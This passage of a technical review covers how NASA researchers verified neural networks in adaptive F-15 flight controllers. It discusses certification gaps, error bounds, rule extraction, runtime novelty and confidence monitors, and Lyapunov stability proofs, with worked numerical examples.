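Some of the gaps come from how engineers develop these controllers. DO-178B expects them to define the tests before writing the code. According to Jacklin, they instead analyse a design, move straight to desktop simulation and keep changing the design until it works. The documentation often leaves out the failed attempts, including some of the life-cycle data that certification needs.

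Flight research did not fill this gap. According to Nelson, the project team at Dryden reviews the software first, followed by an independent panel. The chair of an airworthiness and flight safety board can then clear it alone or refer it to the whole board. These reviews judge whether a particular project is ready to fly. Jacklin notes that research programmes restrict the operating conditions and the kinds of adaptation to show results quickly, leaving later developers to produce a certifiable system.

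Jacklin's requests for further research fall into five areas:

- **Requirements.** He wants precise measures of acceptable adaptive performance, shared simulation benchmarks for comparing controllers, and proof that a simulation is accurate enough to count as evidence.
- **Learning.** Developers need a reliable way to show that an algorithm reaches a correct solution quickly enough, without choosing its settings by trial and error.
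- **Stability.** He asks for a measure of how close an adaptive controller is to instability, and for alternatives to Lyapunov proofs, which he thought most engineers and many officials would find hard to follow.
- **Fault tolerance.** DO-178B recommends safeguards such as two different programs that calculate the same answer. Two learning controllers might disagree along the way even when both are working properly, so a comparison between them could raise false alarms.
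- **Process.** He wants agreed test practices and a certification plan that developers can follow. He hoped that NASA's Integrated Resilient Aircraft Control project, which studied control after damage and other unforeseen problems, would help supply them.

If developers cannot prove that a controller is reliable in all conditions and failures, Jacklin thinks they have only two options. They can reduce the controller's requirements to ones specific enough to test, or they can fly it with monitors that assess it continuously. The first option removes some of the reason to use a controller that learns. If it has to handle only a known list of failures, it starts to resemble a table of stored gains, which engineers already know how to test. The second option makes safety depend partly on the monitors, so developers also need evidence that the monitors will detect trouble in time.

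Jacklin also proposes adding a safety case to the certification plan. The safety case would identify the hazards, explain how the developer controls them and argue that the developer has followed every best practice. He doubts that this would prove the system is safe, but says software developed in the spirit of DO-178B might also be unsafe.

Rushby (2009) offers a stronger argument for this approach in *A Safety-Case Approach for Certifying Adaptive Systems*. He holds that standards such as DO-178B work well in conservative fields, where they can build on lessons from earlier systems, but probably less well where innovation outpaces experience. His slides, *Safety Cases for Adaptive Systems*, describe a safety case as explicit claims, supporting evidence, and arguments that connect the two, which independent assessors then evaluate. This is more demanding than Jacklin's version, because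 an assessor can reject a particular claim even if the developer followed every recommended practice.

Rushby also writes that DO-178B is about correctness, not safety, since it relies on safety analysis done beforehand. A safety case for a learning controller would need to include its behaviour after damage that nobody had described, and Jacklin had found that evidence about that behaviour was missing. Nguyen (2018) still included certification gaps when presenting the field's problems for Ames in *Verification and Validation Challenges for Adaptive Flight Control of Complex Autonomous Systems*.

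## Sensitivity analysis, error bounds and rule extraction for trained networks

Safety-case assessors and DO-178B reviewers need evidence that a person can follow, but people can learn little from reading a neural network's weights, even when the network is tiny.

Schumann uses a small network in the 2002 guide to show how badly scaled data can slow training almost to a halt. The network has one input, one hidden neuron and one output, and it only has to return its input. Its activation function, the hyperbolic tangent (tanh), has a slope of 1 only near zero, so training has to make the first weight very small, to keep the neuron's sum near zero, and the second weight very large, to scale the result back up. For example, weights of about 0.000173 and 5,770 would reproduce inputs between −100 and 100 to within 0.2. A reviewer who saw those weights would probably not guess that the function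 was $y = x$. Rounding the first weight to 0.0002 would make the output about 15% too large for small inputs.

### Slopes, smoothness and scaling

Mackall and colleagues recommend sensitivity analysis, which measures how much the output changes when an input changes slightly. With one input and one output, this is the slope of the curve. With more, engineers collect the slopes in a matrix, the Jacobian, which has one entry for each pair of input and output. For a network with one hidden layer of tanh neurons, the weights determine each slope exactly:

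$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_j} = \sum_i v_i\,\bigl(1-\tanh^2 u_i\bigr)\,w_{ij}$$

Here $w_{ij}$ is the weight from input $j$ to hidden neuron $i$, $u_i$ is the sum the neuron receives, and $v_i$ is the weight from that neuron to the output. Engineers can calculate and plot these slopes anywhere in the flight envelope.

Schumann demonstrated sensitivity analysis on a surface with two smooth areas and a steep transition between them, like one that might occur as an aircraft goes supersonic. He trained a network with two inputs and eight hidden neurons on 656 evenly spaced points. The slopes were small in the smooth areas and large in the transition, which he advised analyzing closely. He also suggested using the slopes to place test points. Where the slope is small, one test point can represent a large area, so testers can concentrate on the steep parts.

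Sensitivity analysis shows reviewers where to look. They still need to know what the slopes should be, because a steep slope near the speed of sound may match the aerodynamics and a gentle one may be wrong. For the F-15's pretrained network, reviewers could compare the slopes with those in the aerodynamic database.

Engineers also need to scale a network's inputs before they compare slopes, because the size of each slope depends on the input's units. Schumann suggests the largest entry in the Jacobian as a measure of overall sensitivity. If an output of the F-15 network changed by the same amount across the whole range of Mach numbers as across the whole range of altitudes, its slope per unit of Mach number would be about 32,000 times its slope per foot. The largest entry would then mostly reflect the choice of units.

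The guide also recommends second derivatives, which measure how quickly the slope changes. These can help reveal a bump between two data points even when the network is accurate at both.

The F-15 specification's test for errors in the network's inputs also used small steps, such as a quarter of a degree for angle of attack and 125 feet for altitude. Changing one input at a time would take 120 runs at each flight condition, while trying every combination would take about 3.7 billion. But changing one input at a time would miss problems that arise only when several sensors are slightly wrong together.

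Schumann's last measure, the condition number, concerns training. It is the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of the Hessian. Near a minimum, the contours of equal error are roughly ellipses, and a large condition number means that these ellipses are long and narrow. A step of the right length for the long direction is then much too long for the narrow one, so training can oscillate or diverge.

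Jacklin noted that quite different weights can work about equally well in learning controllers, and a narrow valley is another reason for this. The exact condition number takes a lot of computation for large networks, because the Hessian of a network with 1,000 weights has a million entries. Schumann describes an estimate that takes less computation and is never higher than the true value. A high estimate therefore proves that the problem is badly conditioned, but a low one is inconclusive.

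### Bounding the error between test points

Schumann's use of one test point for a whole area assumes that the network's output does not change abruptly near that point. Radoslaw Zakrzewski, who worked on fuel systems at the aerospace company Goodrich, replaced this assumption with a calculation in *Verification of a trained neural network accuracy* (2001), which considers networks used in place of large lookup tables. His method measures the error on a uniform grid of test points and then calculates a limit on how much the error can grow between them.

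The limit comes from the Lipschitz constant, a number $K$ such that, for any two inputs $a$ and $b$,

$$|f(a)-f(b)| \le K\,\lVert a-b\rVert$$

The right-hand side is $K$ times the distance between the inputs. For a network with one hidden layer of tanh neurons, engineers can calculate a valid $K$ from the weights:

$$K = \sum_i |v_i|\sqrt{w_{i1}^2+w_{i2}^2+\dots+w_{in}^2}$$

The formula works because the slope of the hyperbolic tangent never exceeds 1. In the network that returns its own input, the two weights multiply to 1, which is the slope of $y = x$. The formula thus gives a useful fact about the network even though a reader could not interpret its weights.

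The lookup table has a Lipschitz constant too. The error is the difference between the network and the table, so it cannot change faster than the sum of the two constants. Suppose that this combined constant is 0.5, that the network has one input, and that the error is at most 0.02 at grid points spaced 0.1 apart. No input is more than 0.05 from a grid point, so the error anywhere between them is at most

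$$0.02 + 0.5\times 0.05 = 0.045$$

With more inputs, the centre of each grid cell is further from its corners, so the bound gets looser. The number of grid points also grows very quickly. The table below keeps the same constant, spacing and grid error, and assumes 100 grid points per input. The times assume 6 microseconds per evaluation, the figure a Stanford group measured in 2022 for a small network on an ordinary processor.

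| Inputs | Largest possible error | Grid points | Time on one processor core |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.045 | 100 | Less than a millisecond |
| 3 | 0.063 | 1 million | 6 seconds |
| 5 | 0.076 | 10 billion | 17 hours |
| 8 | 0.091 | 10 million billion | 1,900 years |

Testing ten billion points is feasible for a network this small, and engineers can split the grid among many processors. The method would have suited the F-15's small pretrained networks, which had three to five inputs each, and might have proved that they met the 15% error limit everywhere. A grid this fine would have had too many points to test for a single network with all eight inputs.

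The bound is often pessimistic because the formula assumes that every neuron reaches its steepest slope at once. A network can therefore be accurate enough even if its bound exceeds the limit. Engineers can try a finer grid, but for a network with five inputs, halving the spacing requires about 32 times as many points.

Zakrzewski's patent, *Method of verifying pretrained neural net mapping for use in safety-critical software*, describes two improvements. The first is to calculate a separate constant for each grid cell, where most neurons are well below their steepest slope. The second is to use the slope of the error at the cell's corners. This slope is small where the network follows the table closely, which makes most of the allowance for the space between the corners small too.

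The proof applies to the network's mathematical formula, but the F-15 runs a program that approximates the hyperbolic tangent, so engineers would have to add the approximation error to the bound. The bound is also on the network's error relative to the table, so the proof could not have revealed the nozzle mistake.

*Verification and validation of neural networks for safety-critical applications*, by Jason Hull, David Ward and Zakrzewski, extended the approach to multilayer networks built from polynomials. The method became the basis of a software tool that the FAA was qualifying in 2002 for checking networks in flight control. Qualifying a tool does not approve any particular network.

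### The fuel gauge

The fuel gauge was a harder case because the fuel surface tilts with the aircraft in flight, so the same mass of fuel can produce different sensor readings. Zakrzewski's network estimated the mass from measurements such as pressure, temperature, acceleration and the travel time of ultrasound. *Verification of performance of a neural network estimator* (Zakrzewski, 2002) adapted his method to networks of this kind, with commercial aircraft in mind.

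The patent's method lays a grid over the physical state of the tank, which may include two tilt angles, the height of the fuel, its temperature and the acceleration. A grid over the sensor readings would not have been enough because the readings depend on each other, so most combinations would never occur in a real tank. There was also no table giving the correct mass for each set of noisy readings. For each state in the grid, a simulation calculates both the true mass and the sensor readings. The network estimates the mass from those readings, and engineers bound its error much as they would for a lookup table.

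Sensor noise adds a term to the error bound equal to the network's Lipschitz constant times the largest possible noise. If the constant is 0.5 and the noise is at most 0.01, the noise can add up to 0.005 to the error. A finer grid does not reduce this term.

The guarantee depends on the simulation, so according to the patent, certification may have to include the simulation and the physical sensors as well as the network. If engineers doubt the simulation, they can increase the noise allowance to cover the difference between it and real tanks, but they need measurements from those tanks to decide how large the allowance should be.

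According to a related patent, *Liquid gauging apparatus using a time delay neural network*, a single set of readings does not uniquely determine the state of the tank while the aircraft is changing attitude. An error bound calculated for fuel at rest would not cover these changes in attitude.

In *Method and apparatus for randomized verification of neural nets*, Zakrzewski also used random testing, which can require fewer samples than a grid. If a network passes $n$ random tests without a failure, testers can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about $3/n$. Showing a rate below one in a billion therefore takes about 3 billion passes, regardless of the number of inputs to the network. This result is weaker than a grid-based guarantee because it allows rare failures and holds only if inputs occur as often in the tests as they do in service.

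In *Verifying Inverse Model Neural Networks* (2022), Sidrane, Katz and colleagues, the Stanford group whose timing appears in the table above, returned to the fuel gauge with a method that does not need a grid. Their network has three hidden layers. Each hidden neuron outputs its input sum when that is positive and zero otherwise, so it is either off or linear. The method represents that choice as a variable that can be 0 or 1, and encloses the curved parts of the tank model between straight-line segments. An optimisation program then searches the whole system for the largest error.

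The tank model still contained a lookup table for fuel height, which divided the problem into 7,488 cells. The program checked them all in about an hour and a half on 148 processor cores. The network had twelve inputs, far too many to test on a fine grid of readings. Its worst error was about 15%, and the largest error in most cells was between 5% and 10%. Sidrane and colleagues suggest that the network may need retraining.

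They also tested 63,000 random samples at each fuel level and found errors much smaller than the bounds. But when they ran the optimiser's worst cases through the original tank model, the errors were almost as large as the bounds, which showed that the bounds were not too pessimistic and that random testing had missed the worst cases. For the F-15 network, this suggests that a maximum error measured at test points could be well below the true maximum, especially in the networks with more inputs.

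Sidrane and colleagues limited each of the twelve noise sources to three standard deviations, so the bounds cover 96.81% of the noise distribution rather than all possible noise. They write that the method cannot handle the largest networks, with a million or more parameters.

### Rules from the Dynamic Cell Structure

An error bound doesn't describe what a network has learned, so NASA also funded research on translating networks into rules that people can read. In *Rule Extraction From Dynamic Cell Structure Neural Networks* (2004), Darrah, Taylor and Skias did this for the online-learning network of the first IFCS generation. They adapted a method for a similar type of network because existing methods were too specific to use directly.

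The DCS assigns each input to the cell with the nearest centre. The procedure uses these assignments:

1. Train the network and record the nearest cell for each data point.
2. Group the data points that belong to the same cell.
3. For each group, find the smallest and largest value of every input.
4. Join these ranges with "and" to form the "if" part of a rule.
5. Add a "then" part, which is a category if the network classifies things, or a range for each output if it calculates numbers.

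The procedure produces one rule per cell. Darrah and colleagues first tested it on a standard set of measurements of 150 iris flowers from three species. They trained the network on four fifths of the flowers, used the rest for testing, and repeated this until they had tested every flower. The rules and the network agreed on 82% of the classifications and disagreed on about 27 flowers.

Rules that differ from the network's behavior almost one time in five are poor support for a safety argument, because a reviewer who approves them learns little about the network. The figure also comes from flower data, so it could be higher or lower for flight data. Darrah and colleagues had not settled on a way to measure accuracy for flight data.

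The researchers trained five networks on flight data from an F-15 simulator at West Virginia University. The table shows two rules from the network for pitching moment, with rounded values.

| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **If** Mach number | 0.739 to 0.774 | 0.774 to 0.789 |
| **and** altitude (feet) | 20,271 to 21,234 | 19,860 to 20,264 |
| **and** angle of attack (degrees) | 2.15 to 2.46 | 1.83 to 2.14 |
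| **and** sideslip (degrees) | −0.079 to 0.004 | −0.022 to 0.021 |
| **then** pitching-moment derivative for angle of attack | 0.346 to 0.409 | 0.406 to 0.478 |
| **and** derivative for stabilator | 0 | 0 |

An engineer can learn more from this than from the weights. The two ranges for the angle-of-attack derivative meet, which suggests a fairly smooth transition between the cells. The stabilator derivative is exactly zero in both cells. A reviewer would want to know whether zero was correct for those data or the network had failed to learn that output.

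The rules have gaps, however. At Mach 0.76, 20,000 feet, an angle of attack of 2.3 degrees and no sideslip, the altitude fits only cell 2, while the speed and angle of attack fit only cell 1, so neither rule applies. The network still assigns the point to some cell and returns an answer.

A rule can also cover points outside its cell. Suppose a network has two inputs and two cells, with centre A at (0, 0) and centre B at (1, 1). The boundary between them is the line where the inputs add up to 1. If the training points for cell A include (0.9, 0) and (0, 0.9), its rule covers every point with both inputs between 0 and 0.9. That includes (0.8, 0.8), which is much closer to B, so the network uses cell B there even though the rule for A also applies.

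These errors arise because the rules describe boxes and the cells have slanted edges. Darrah and colleagues considered describing the cells' true shapes, but warned that the result might be no easier to understand than the network's weights. The "then" part of each rule is also approximate, because it gives the range of values in the data for that cell, and the network's output between data points could fall outside that range.

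The rules are more useful for finding particular mistakes. Darrah and colleagues compared them with the project's software requirements, which specified the permitted ranges of the inputs. If the software started the first two cells at zero, for example, a cell could extend to a Mach number or altitude outside the flight envelope, and its rule would show this. Engineers could also look at how the outputs change from one rule to the next where smooth transitions are required. Darrah and colleagues suggested passing the rules to a model checker, a program that searches all possible states of a system for violations of a requirement, but its proofs would apply to the rules, not the network.

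### What remains valid once learning resumes

The fuel-gauge and lookup-table methods work because the weights are fixed, and Zakrzewski's patent excludes networks that learn in operation. If the software limits each weight, engineers could bound how sharply the output can change with its inputs by calculating a Lipschitz constant for the worst permitted combination of weights. They still couldn't bound the error without knowing the correct outputs.

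Rules extracted before flight have the same weakness. In the two-cell example, suppose learning moves centre B from (1, 1) to (0.6, 0.6). The point (0.4, 0.4) then belongs to B instead of A, so the old rule for A is wrong there even though A has not moved. The DCS can also add cells, which have no old rules.

Darrah and colleagues acknowledge that the rules extracted from an online-learning network describe it only at one moment. They suggest extracting rules repeatedly to track how the network changes, which could help engineers understand a simulated failure or a past flight. Rules approved before take-off could reveal a bad initial setting, but they provide no evidence about what the network will learn after damage.

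The second-generation sigma-pi network had no cells to turn into rules. In *Adaptive verification for an on-line learning neural-based flight control system*, Broderick (2005) planned to run it through simulated flights, analyse the weights statistically and extract rules from the results. His doctoral work was unfinished, and he left for future research the question of whether the weights settle. The F-15 version was already fairly readable, because a reviewer could see which product of inputs each weight multiplied.

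## Runtime novelty and confidence monitors for the online-learning networks

Neither rules extracted before take-off nor preflight tests can cover what an online-learning network will learn after the aircraft is damaged. Two research groups therefore worked on runtime monitors, which check the network while it operates. At West Virginia University, a group that included Yan Liu and Bojan Cukic built monitors for the first-generation Dynamic Cell Structure (DCS) network. At NASA Ames, Pramod Gupta and Johann Schumann built one for the second-generation sigma-pi network.

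### How the Dynamic Cell Structure learns

Jörg Bruske and Gerald Sommer published the DCS design in 1995. Each cell has a centre, which is a point in the network's input space, and a set of stored output values. Links of varying strength join neighbouring cells. For each new data point, the algorithm takes these steps:

1. It finds the best-matching cell, whose centre is nearest to the point, and the second-best.
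2. It sets the link between those two cells to full strength.
3. It multiplies the best-matching cell's other links by a number slightly below 1, and deletes any link that has become too weak.
4. It moves the best-matching cell a small part of the way towards the point, and that cell's linked neighbours a smaller part.
5. It adjusts the stored output values to reduce the error, and adds the remaining error to a running total for the best-matching cell.

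If the error stays too high, the algorithm inserts a new cell between the cell with the largest total error and the linked neighbour with the next most error. The network calculates its output by combining the stored values of the best-matching cell and its linked neighbours, giving more weight to cells nearer the input.

Suppose that Mach number is the only input and that cells A, B and C have centres at 0.60, 0.70 and 0.90. The aircraft flies at Mach 0.72, so B is the best match and A the second-best. If B moves a tenth of the way towards 0.72 and its neighbours a hundredth, the new centres are 0.702, 0.6012 and 0.8982. The link from A to B rises to full strength, while a link of 0.5 from B to C is multiplied by 0.9 and falls to 0.45. If the algorithm deletes links below 0.1, the link from B to C disappears after 16 such points, or less than a second of steady flight at 20 points a second.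 C then stops contributing to outputs near B, although nothing about the aircraft has changed.

The links record which cells are neighbours in the data. Liu, Cukic and colleagues (2005), in *Predicting with Confidence*, call the DCS topology-preserving for this reason, and write that in theory this lets it learn from a much wider variety of complex data. However, Liu, Yerramalla and colleagues (2004), in *An Approach to V&V of Embedded Adaptive Systems*, reported experiments in which the network had difficulty learning when data arrived at varying rates, were very uniform, or changed abruptly. Steady flight produces uniform data and sudden damage produces abrupt changes, so the F-15 network would have encountered both.

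### Drawing a boundary around normal flight

The group's first monitor examines the data before the network learns from them. It uses support vector data description, a method that D. M. J. Tax and R. P. W. Duin developed in the late 1990s. The method needs only examples of normal flight and treats everything outside them as novel. An ordinary classifier would also need examples of abnormal flight, and nobody can collect examples of every kind of damage.

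In its simplest form, the method finds the smallest ball that contains all the normal data. For data points $x_i$, it looks for a centre $a$ and the smallest radius $R$ such that

$$\lVert x_i-a\rVert^2 \le R^2 \quad\text{for every } i$$

The centre is a weighted average of the data, $a=\sum_i c_i x_i$, in which the coefficients $c_i$ are never negative and add up to 1. Most of the coefficients are zero, and the rest belong to the points on the surface of the ball, called support objects, so the software needs only those to test a new point.

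Flight data seldom fill a ball. To fit other shapes, the method replaces the ordinary product of two points with the Gaussian kernel $k(x,y)=\exp(-\lVert x-y\rVert^2/s^2)$, which is 1 when the points are identical and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The squared distance of a new point $z$ from the centre becomes

$$d^2(z)=1-2\sum_i c_i\,k(z,x_i)+\sum_{i,j}c_ic_j\,k(x_i,x_j)$$

and the monitor treats $z$ as novel if $d^2(z)$ exceeds $R^2$.

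With two normal points at 0 and 1 and $s=1$, each point has a coefficient of one half, and $R^2$ is about 0.32. A new point at 0.5 scores 0.13 and is inside the boundary, while one at 3 scores 1.67 and is well outside. But a point at 30 scores only 1.68, because the kernel is already almost zero at 3. The score therefore separates normal from abnormal data much better than it separates serious damage from very serious damage.

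The calculation must also be fast enough to use in flight. Liu (2005), in *Validating a neural network-based online adaptive system*, sped it up by splitting the data into parts, solving each part and combining the results. For $n$ data points, this reduced the number of steps from the order of $n^3$ to the order of $n^{3/2}\log n$. With 800 points, that is about 2,300 times fewer steps, ignoring constant factors.

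### Two simulated failures and the missing false-alarm count

Liu and colleagues tested the monitor on data from the university's F-15 simulator, which produced 20 frames a second. Each frame was a point in seven dimensions that combined sensor readings with three of the derivative errors that the DCS learns. Liu and colleagues count four sensor readings but name only Mach number, angle of attack and altitude.

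Liu and colleagues drew the boundary from 800 frames of one 40-second run of normal flight. They then simulated two failures in separate runs of about 10 seconds, each with the failure at frame 100. The left stabilator locked at 3 degrees in one run, and the right aileron lost half of its surface in the other. The novelty score peaked after frame 100 in both runs and was higher for the damaged aileron, which they regarded as the more severe failure.

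They describe the detection as "reasonably effective and accurate", but do not report the monitor's false-alarm rate. The two runs together contained only about 200 frames of undamaged flight. By the rule of thumb for random tests, even 200 independent frames without an alarm would show only that the false-alarm rate is below about 1.5%. At 20 frames a second, that would still allow more than 1,000 false alarms an hour. Consecutive frames are also very similar, so 200 of them provide less evidence than 200 independent tests.

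The boundary came from 40 seconds of flying, but the F-15 project covered a wide range of speeds and altitudes, so healthy flight at a speed missing from those 40 seconds could fall outside the boundary. The monitor could also have flagged the healthy aircraft throughout a flight if the simulator did not reproduce the nozzle error in the real aircraft's pretrained network.

Moving the boundary outwards produces fewer alarms but misses more failures. Liu and colleagues recommend that engineers set the threshold in advance, after enough testing in each field of use, but they do not give a value or an acceptable false-alarm rate. To show with 95% confidence that false alarms occur less than once in 100 flying hours, for example, engineers would need about 300 hours of healthy flight without a false alarm.

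### Separating a disturbance from a failure

In the 2004 design, the monitor could block abnormal data from reaching the network. This protects the network from faulty sensor data, but data from a damaged aircraft are also abnormal, and the network has to learn from them.

Liu, Cukic and colleagues (2006), in *Monitoring techniques for an online neuro-adaptive controller*, described a monitor that separates passing disturbances, such as sensor noise, from lasting failures by considering how novel the data are and how long the novelty lasts. It filters out disturbances and lets data from a failure through to the network. In their tests on the F-15 system, the monitor filtered out disturbances and detected the failures.

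This solution slows the system's response, because a monitor must observe a disturbance for a while before it can determine how long it will last. According to the 2006 paper, however, the system must respond to extreme changes as quickly as possible. Waiting for ten frames, for example, delays learning by half a second. The wait must be long enough to keep noise out of the network but short enough to help a pilot whose aircraft has just lost part of a wing.

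### Watching whether the network has settled

A second set of monitors tracked the network's learning. Proofs that a network's learning converges (see the next section) cover only data that do not change over time. Yerramalla (2005), in *Stability monitoring and analysis of online learning neural networks*, therefore developed monitors for changing data.

These monitors are based on the idea of a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity whose steady decrease proves that errors stay bounded or shrink. Liu and colleagues used four such quantities for the DCS. Each compares distances between cells with distances in the training data, so a low value means that the graph of cells represents the data well. An engineer can watch four curves instead of several dozen plots of individual inputs and cells.

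The curves showed no large spikes before the failures and a clear spike at frame 100. After the stabilator locked, they fell close to zero within about 50 frames, or 2.5 seconds. They took longer to fall after the aileron damage. Liu and colleagues interpret the spike as a period when the network is not yet compensating for the failure and its output deserves little confidence, which is also when a pilot would need the most help.

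A low value after the spike shows only that the network has fitted the data it received, which are estimates of the aircraft's derivatives. If those estimates are wrong, a network that reproduces them will also be wrong, but the monitor will still show a successful recovery.

Yerramalla went further than the novelty work on the question of thresholds, evaluating the stability monitors with receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curves. These plot how many real problems a monitor detects against how many false alarms it raises as the threshold changes. An engineer can use such a curve to choose a threshold once someone has decided how many false alarms are acceptable for each additional failure detected. Yerramalla also derived a way to predict, from the size of a disturbance, how many learning cycles the network needs to become stable again. A test plan could use that prediction as an expected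 result, which Jacklin had found hard to supply for learning systems.

### The validity index

The stability monitors suit a network that learns from each data point as it arrives. The DCS could also collect data in a buffer and learn in batches. Liu, Cukic and colleagues considered the stability monitors ineffective for this second mode because they had designed the monitors to catch rapid changes, so they used a validity index instead.

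The index measures confidence in each output of the DCS. According to Liu, the software collects the necessary statistics while the network adapts, and the calculation is simple and efficient. In experiments with the F-15 system, the index revealed poor fits where data were sparse or the network had not learned enough.

Suppose that each cell records how many data points it has matched and how widely its errors vary. In a simplified calculation, the uncertainty in a cell's average error is the standard deviation of its errors divided by the square root of the number of points. If the standard deviation is 0.1, the uncertainty is 0.01 for a cell with 100 points and 0.05 for a cell with 4, so an output from the second cell deserves much less confidence.

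Like the stability monitors, an index of this kind measures errors against the data the network received. It could therefore give a high rating to outputs in roll and yaw, even though the flight estimates of some derivatives there were poor. It would also need to discard old statistics after damage. Otherwise, a cell that had matched 100 points on the healthy aircraft would seem well supported, although none of those points came from the damaged aircraft.

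### The Ames confidence tool

Gupta and Schumann's confidence tool has a similar purpose for the sigma-pi network. Gupta and colleagues describe it as Bayesian, meaning that it treats the weights as uncertain and updates their probabilities as data arrive. It then calculates how uncertain the network's output is. The standard derivation of this uncertainty is short because the network is a weighted sum of known products.

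Let $\phi(x)$ be the list of products that the network forms from its inputs $x$. The output is then $w^{\mathsf T}\phi(x)$, the sum of each weight times its product. Two assumptions are needed:

- Before any data arrive, each weight follows a normal distribution around zero with variance $1/\alpha$.
- Each observed value $t_n$ equals the correct network output plus random noise with variance $1/\beta$.

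The numbers $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are called precisions, because a larger value means less uncertainty. Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of the weights before the data by the probability of the data given the weights:

$$p(w\mid\text{data})\propto\exp\Bigl(-\tfrac{\alpha}{2}\,w^{\mathsf T}w-\tfrac{\beta}{2}\sum_n\bigl(t_n-w^{\mathsf T}\phi(x_n)\bigr)^2\Bigr)$$

The expression in the brackets is quadratic in the weights, so the result is another normal distribution. Its centre gives the most probable weights. Its spread is the inverse of the matrix

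$$A=\alpha I+\beta\sum_n\phi(x_n)\,\phi(x_n)^{\mathsf T}$$

An error in the weights changes the output in proportion to $\phi(x)$, which contributes a variance of $\phi(x)^{\mathsf T}A^{-1}\phi(x)$. The noise is independent of that error, so the two variances add up:

$$\sigma^2(x)=\frac{1}{\beta}+\phi(x)^{\mathsf T}A^{-1}\phi(x)$$

The first term does not depend on the amount of data, while the second shrinks as data accumulate and is larger for inputs unlike those already in the data.

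### The simulation results

Gupta and colleagues tested the tool in Dryden's F-15 simulator at 20,000 feet and Mach 0.75. They simulated a canard failure, and at about the same time the pilot began a series of doublets, quick stick movements in one direction and then the other. The confidence interval around the network's output was narrow before the failure, widened considerably afterward, and became much narrower as the pilot's later commands gave the network more to learn from. They plot these intervals but do not give their widths or say how wide an interval would be unacceptable.

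They interpret the narrowing as a clear sign that the network was learning to handle the failure, but the formula supports a more cautious reading. The matrix $A$ contains the inputs but none of the observed values, so with fixed $\alpha$ and $\beta$ the interval narrows as data accumulate, whether or not the network's outputs are correct. For the same reason, a failure cannot widen the interval by itself unless the software revises its precisions or discounts old data. The doublets began at about the time of the failure, so the unusual inputs they produced may have caused some of the widening.

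Jacklin's slides also show the tool's output for the pitch axis after a 2-degree failure of the left stabilator. Jacklin lists the tool as tested on Dryden's IFCS F-15 but doesn't specify whether he means the aircraft or its simulator. High confidence coincided with small control errors, which is encouraging, but a single failure isn't enough to determine how often the tool would make the dangerous mistake of indicating high confidence when errors were large.

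### A narrow interval around a wrong answer

A network with one weight shows how this could happen. Suppose that the output is $wx$, that $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=100$, and that the network has seen ten samples, all with an input of 1 and an observed value of 1. Then

$$A=1+100\times10\times1^2=1001$$

and the most probable weight is $1000/1001$, or about 0.999. The standard deviation of the output at an input of 1 is $\sqrt{0.01+1/1001}$, about 0.105. At an input of 5 it is $\sqrt{0.01+25/1001}$, about 0.187. The tool correctly shows more uncertainty far from the data.

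Now suppose that the true relationship is $y=x^2$. It fits all ten samples perfectly, because $1^2=1$. At an input of 5 the true value is 25, while the network's output is about 5. The error of 20 is more than 100 times the standard deviation. Collecting more data at the same input makes matters worse:

| Samples at input 1 | Standard deviation at input 1 | Standard deviation at input 5 | Error at input 5, in standard deviations |
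|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.105 | 0.187 | 107 |
| 100 | 0.100 | 0.112 | 179 |
| 1,000 | 0.100 | 0.101 | 198 |

The estimate holds only if the model has the right form. The derivation allows any value of $w$ but assumes the output does not depend on $x^2$. A sigma-pi network can include a squared term, but its designers would have to add it before knowing what the damage was.

Jacklin and colleagues identify a different weakness, that the tool cannot tell a local solution from the global one. This matters for networks with hidden layers, but the sigma-pi network's output is linear in its weights, so its squared error has no local minima worse than the global one. For that network, the missing terms are the larger concern.

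The example also shows what happens after sudden damage. If the observed value at input 1 changes from 1 to 2 and ten more samples arrive, the most probable weight is about 1.5 and the standard deviation is now about 0.10, so both the old and the new samples lie about five standard deviations from the network's output. A monitor could detect this mismatch by checking how often recent observations fall outside the predicted interval. That check would also catch a wrong model form, but only once the aircraft reached conditions where the model was wrong.

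### Acting on a warning

Both groups envisioned monitors that would intervene. In the West Virginia design, safety monitors would filter the network's inputs and stop unsafe adjustments from reaching the controller. Jacklin and colleagues suggested using the confidence tool's output to stop and restart adaptation, and thought a modified version of the tool could guarantee the network's maximum error for certification. The one-weight example counts against such a guarantee, because a variance calculated from an incorrect model does not bound the error.

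Stopping adaptation is not a safe default either. In Gupta's simulation, the interval was widest just after the failure, so a rule that stopped learning whenever confidence was low could freeze the weights just when the network most needed to change them. The aircraft would then keep flying with only partly learned corrections.

In the published simulations, people interpreted the curves that the monitors produced. Liu and colleagues describe an engineer who studies the recovery after a failure, compares alternative designs and prepares recommendations for the safety board. The monitors are useful for this development work, where engineers can tolerate false alarms that would be unacceptable in a cockpit. The DCS flew only open-loop, so a monitor's warning could not have changed the aircraft's behavior. The sigma-pi network did influence the controls in 2006, and NASA's safeguards for it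 were command limits and reversion.

Neither kind of monitor had a threshold that could have justified giving the networks more authority. Jacklin and colleagues count it as a strength of the confidence tool that engineers need to choose only two tuning parameters, which they can calculate from preliminary information about process and measurement noise. Those parameters determine the width of the confidence interval, but deciding when it is too wide would require knowing how large an error in the network's command the damaged aircraft could tolerate.

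## Lyapunov proofs and stability margins for adaptive controllers

Because a monitor reacts only after a problem has begun, NASA's researchers also wanted to rule out some problems before flight by proving that learning could not make a controller unstable. They mostly used a method that the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov published in 1892.

In Lyapunov's method, engineers look for a function $V$ of a system's errors that behaves like the energy of a marble rolling in a bowl. They can tell without calculating the marble's path that it will end up at the bottom, because friction keeps removing its energy and it can never climb higher than that energy allows.

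### The conditions a reviewer checks

Mackall and colleagues wrote that IFCS planned to use a Lyapunov proof, and listed five properties of the function that reviewers can verify:

1. It is continuous and has continuous first partial derivatives.
2. It is positive everywhere except at the equilibrium, the state in which nothing changes.
3. It is zero at the equilibrium.
4. It goes to infinity as the errors do.
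5. Its change from one step to the next is negative everywhere except at the equilibrium.

The fourth property is easy to overlook. The first term of $V = x^2/(1+x^2) + y^2$, for example, never exceeds 1, so $V$ could keep falling while $y$ shrank and the error $x$ grew forever.

The fifth property determines how strong the conclusion is, and Liu and colleagues distinguish three grades. If $V$ never increases, the system is stable, meaning errors that start small stay small. If $V$ always decreases, the errors also approach zero, at least when they start small enough. In the strongest grade, global asymptotic stability, the errors approach zero from every starting point.

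### A proof for one adapted gain

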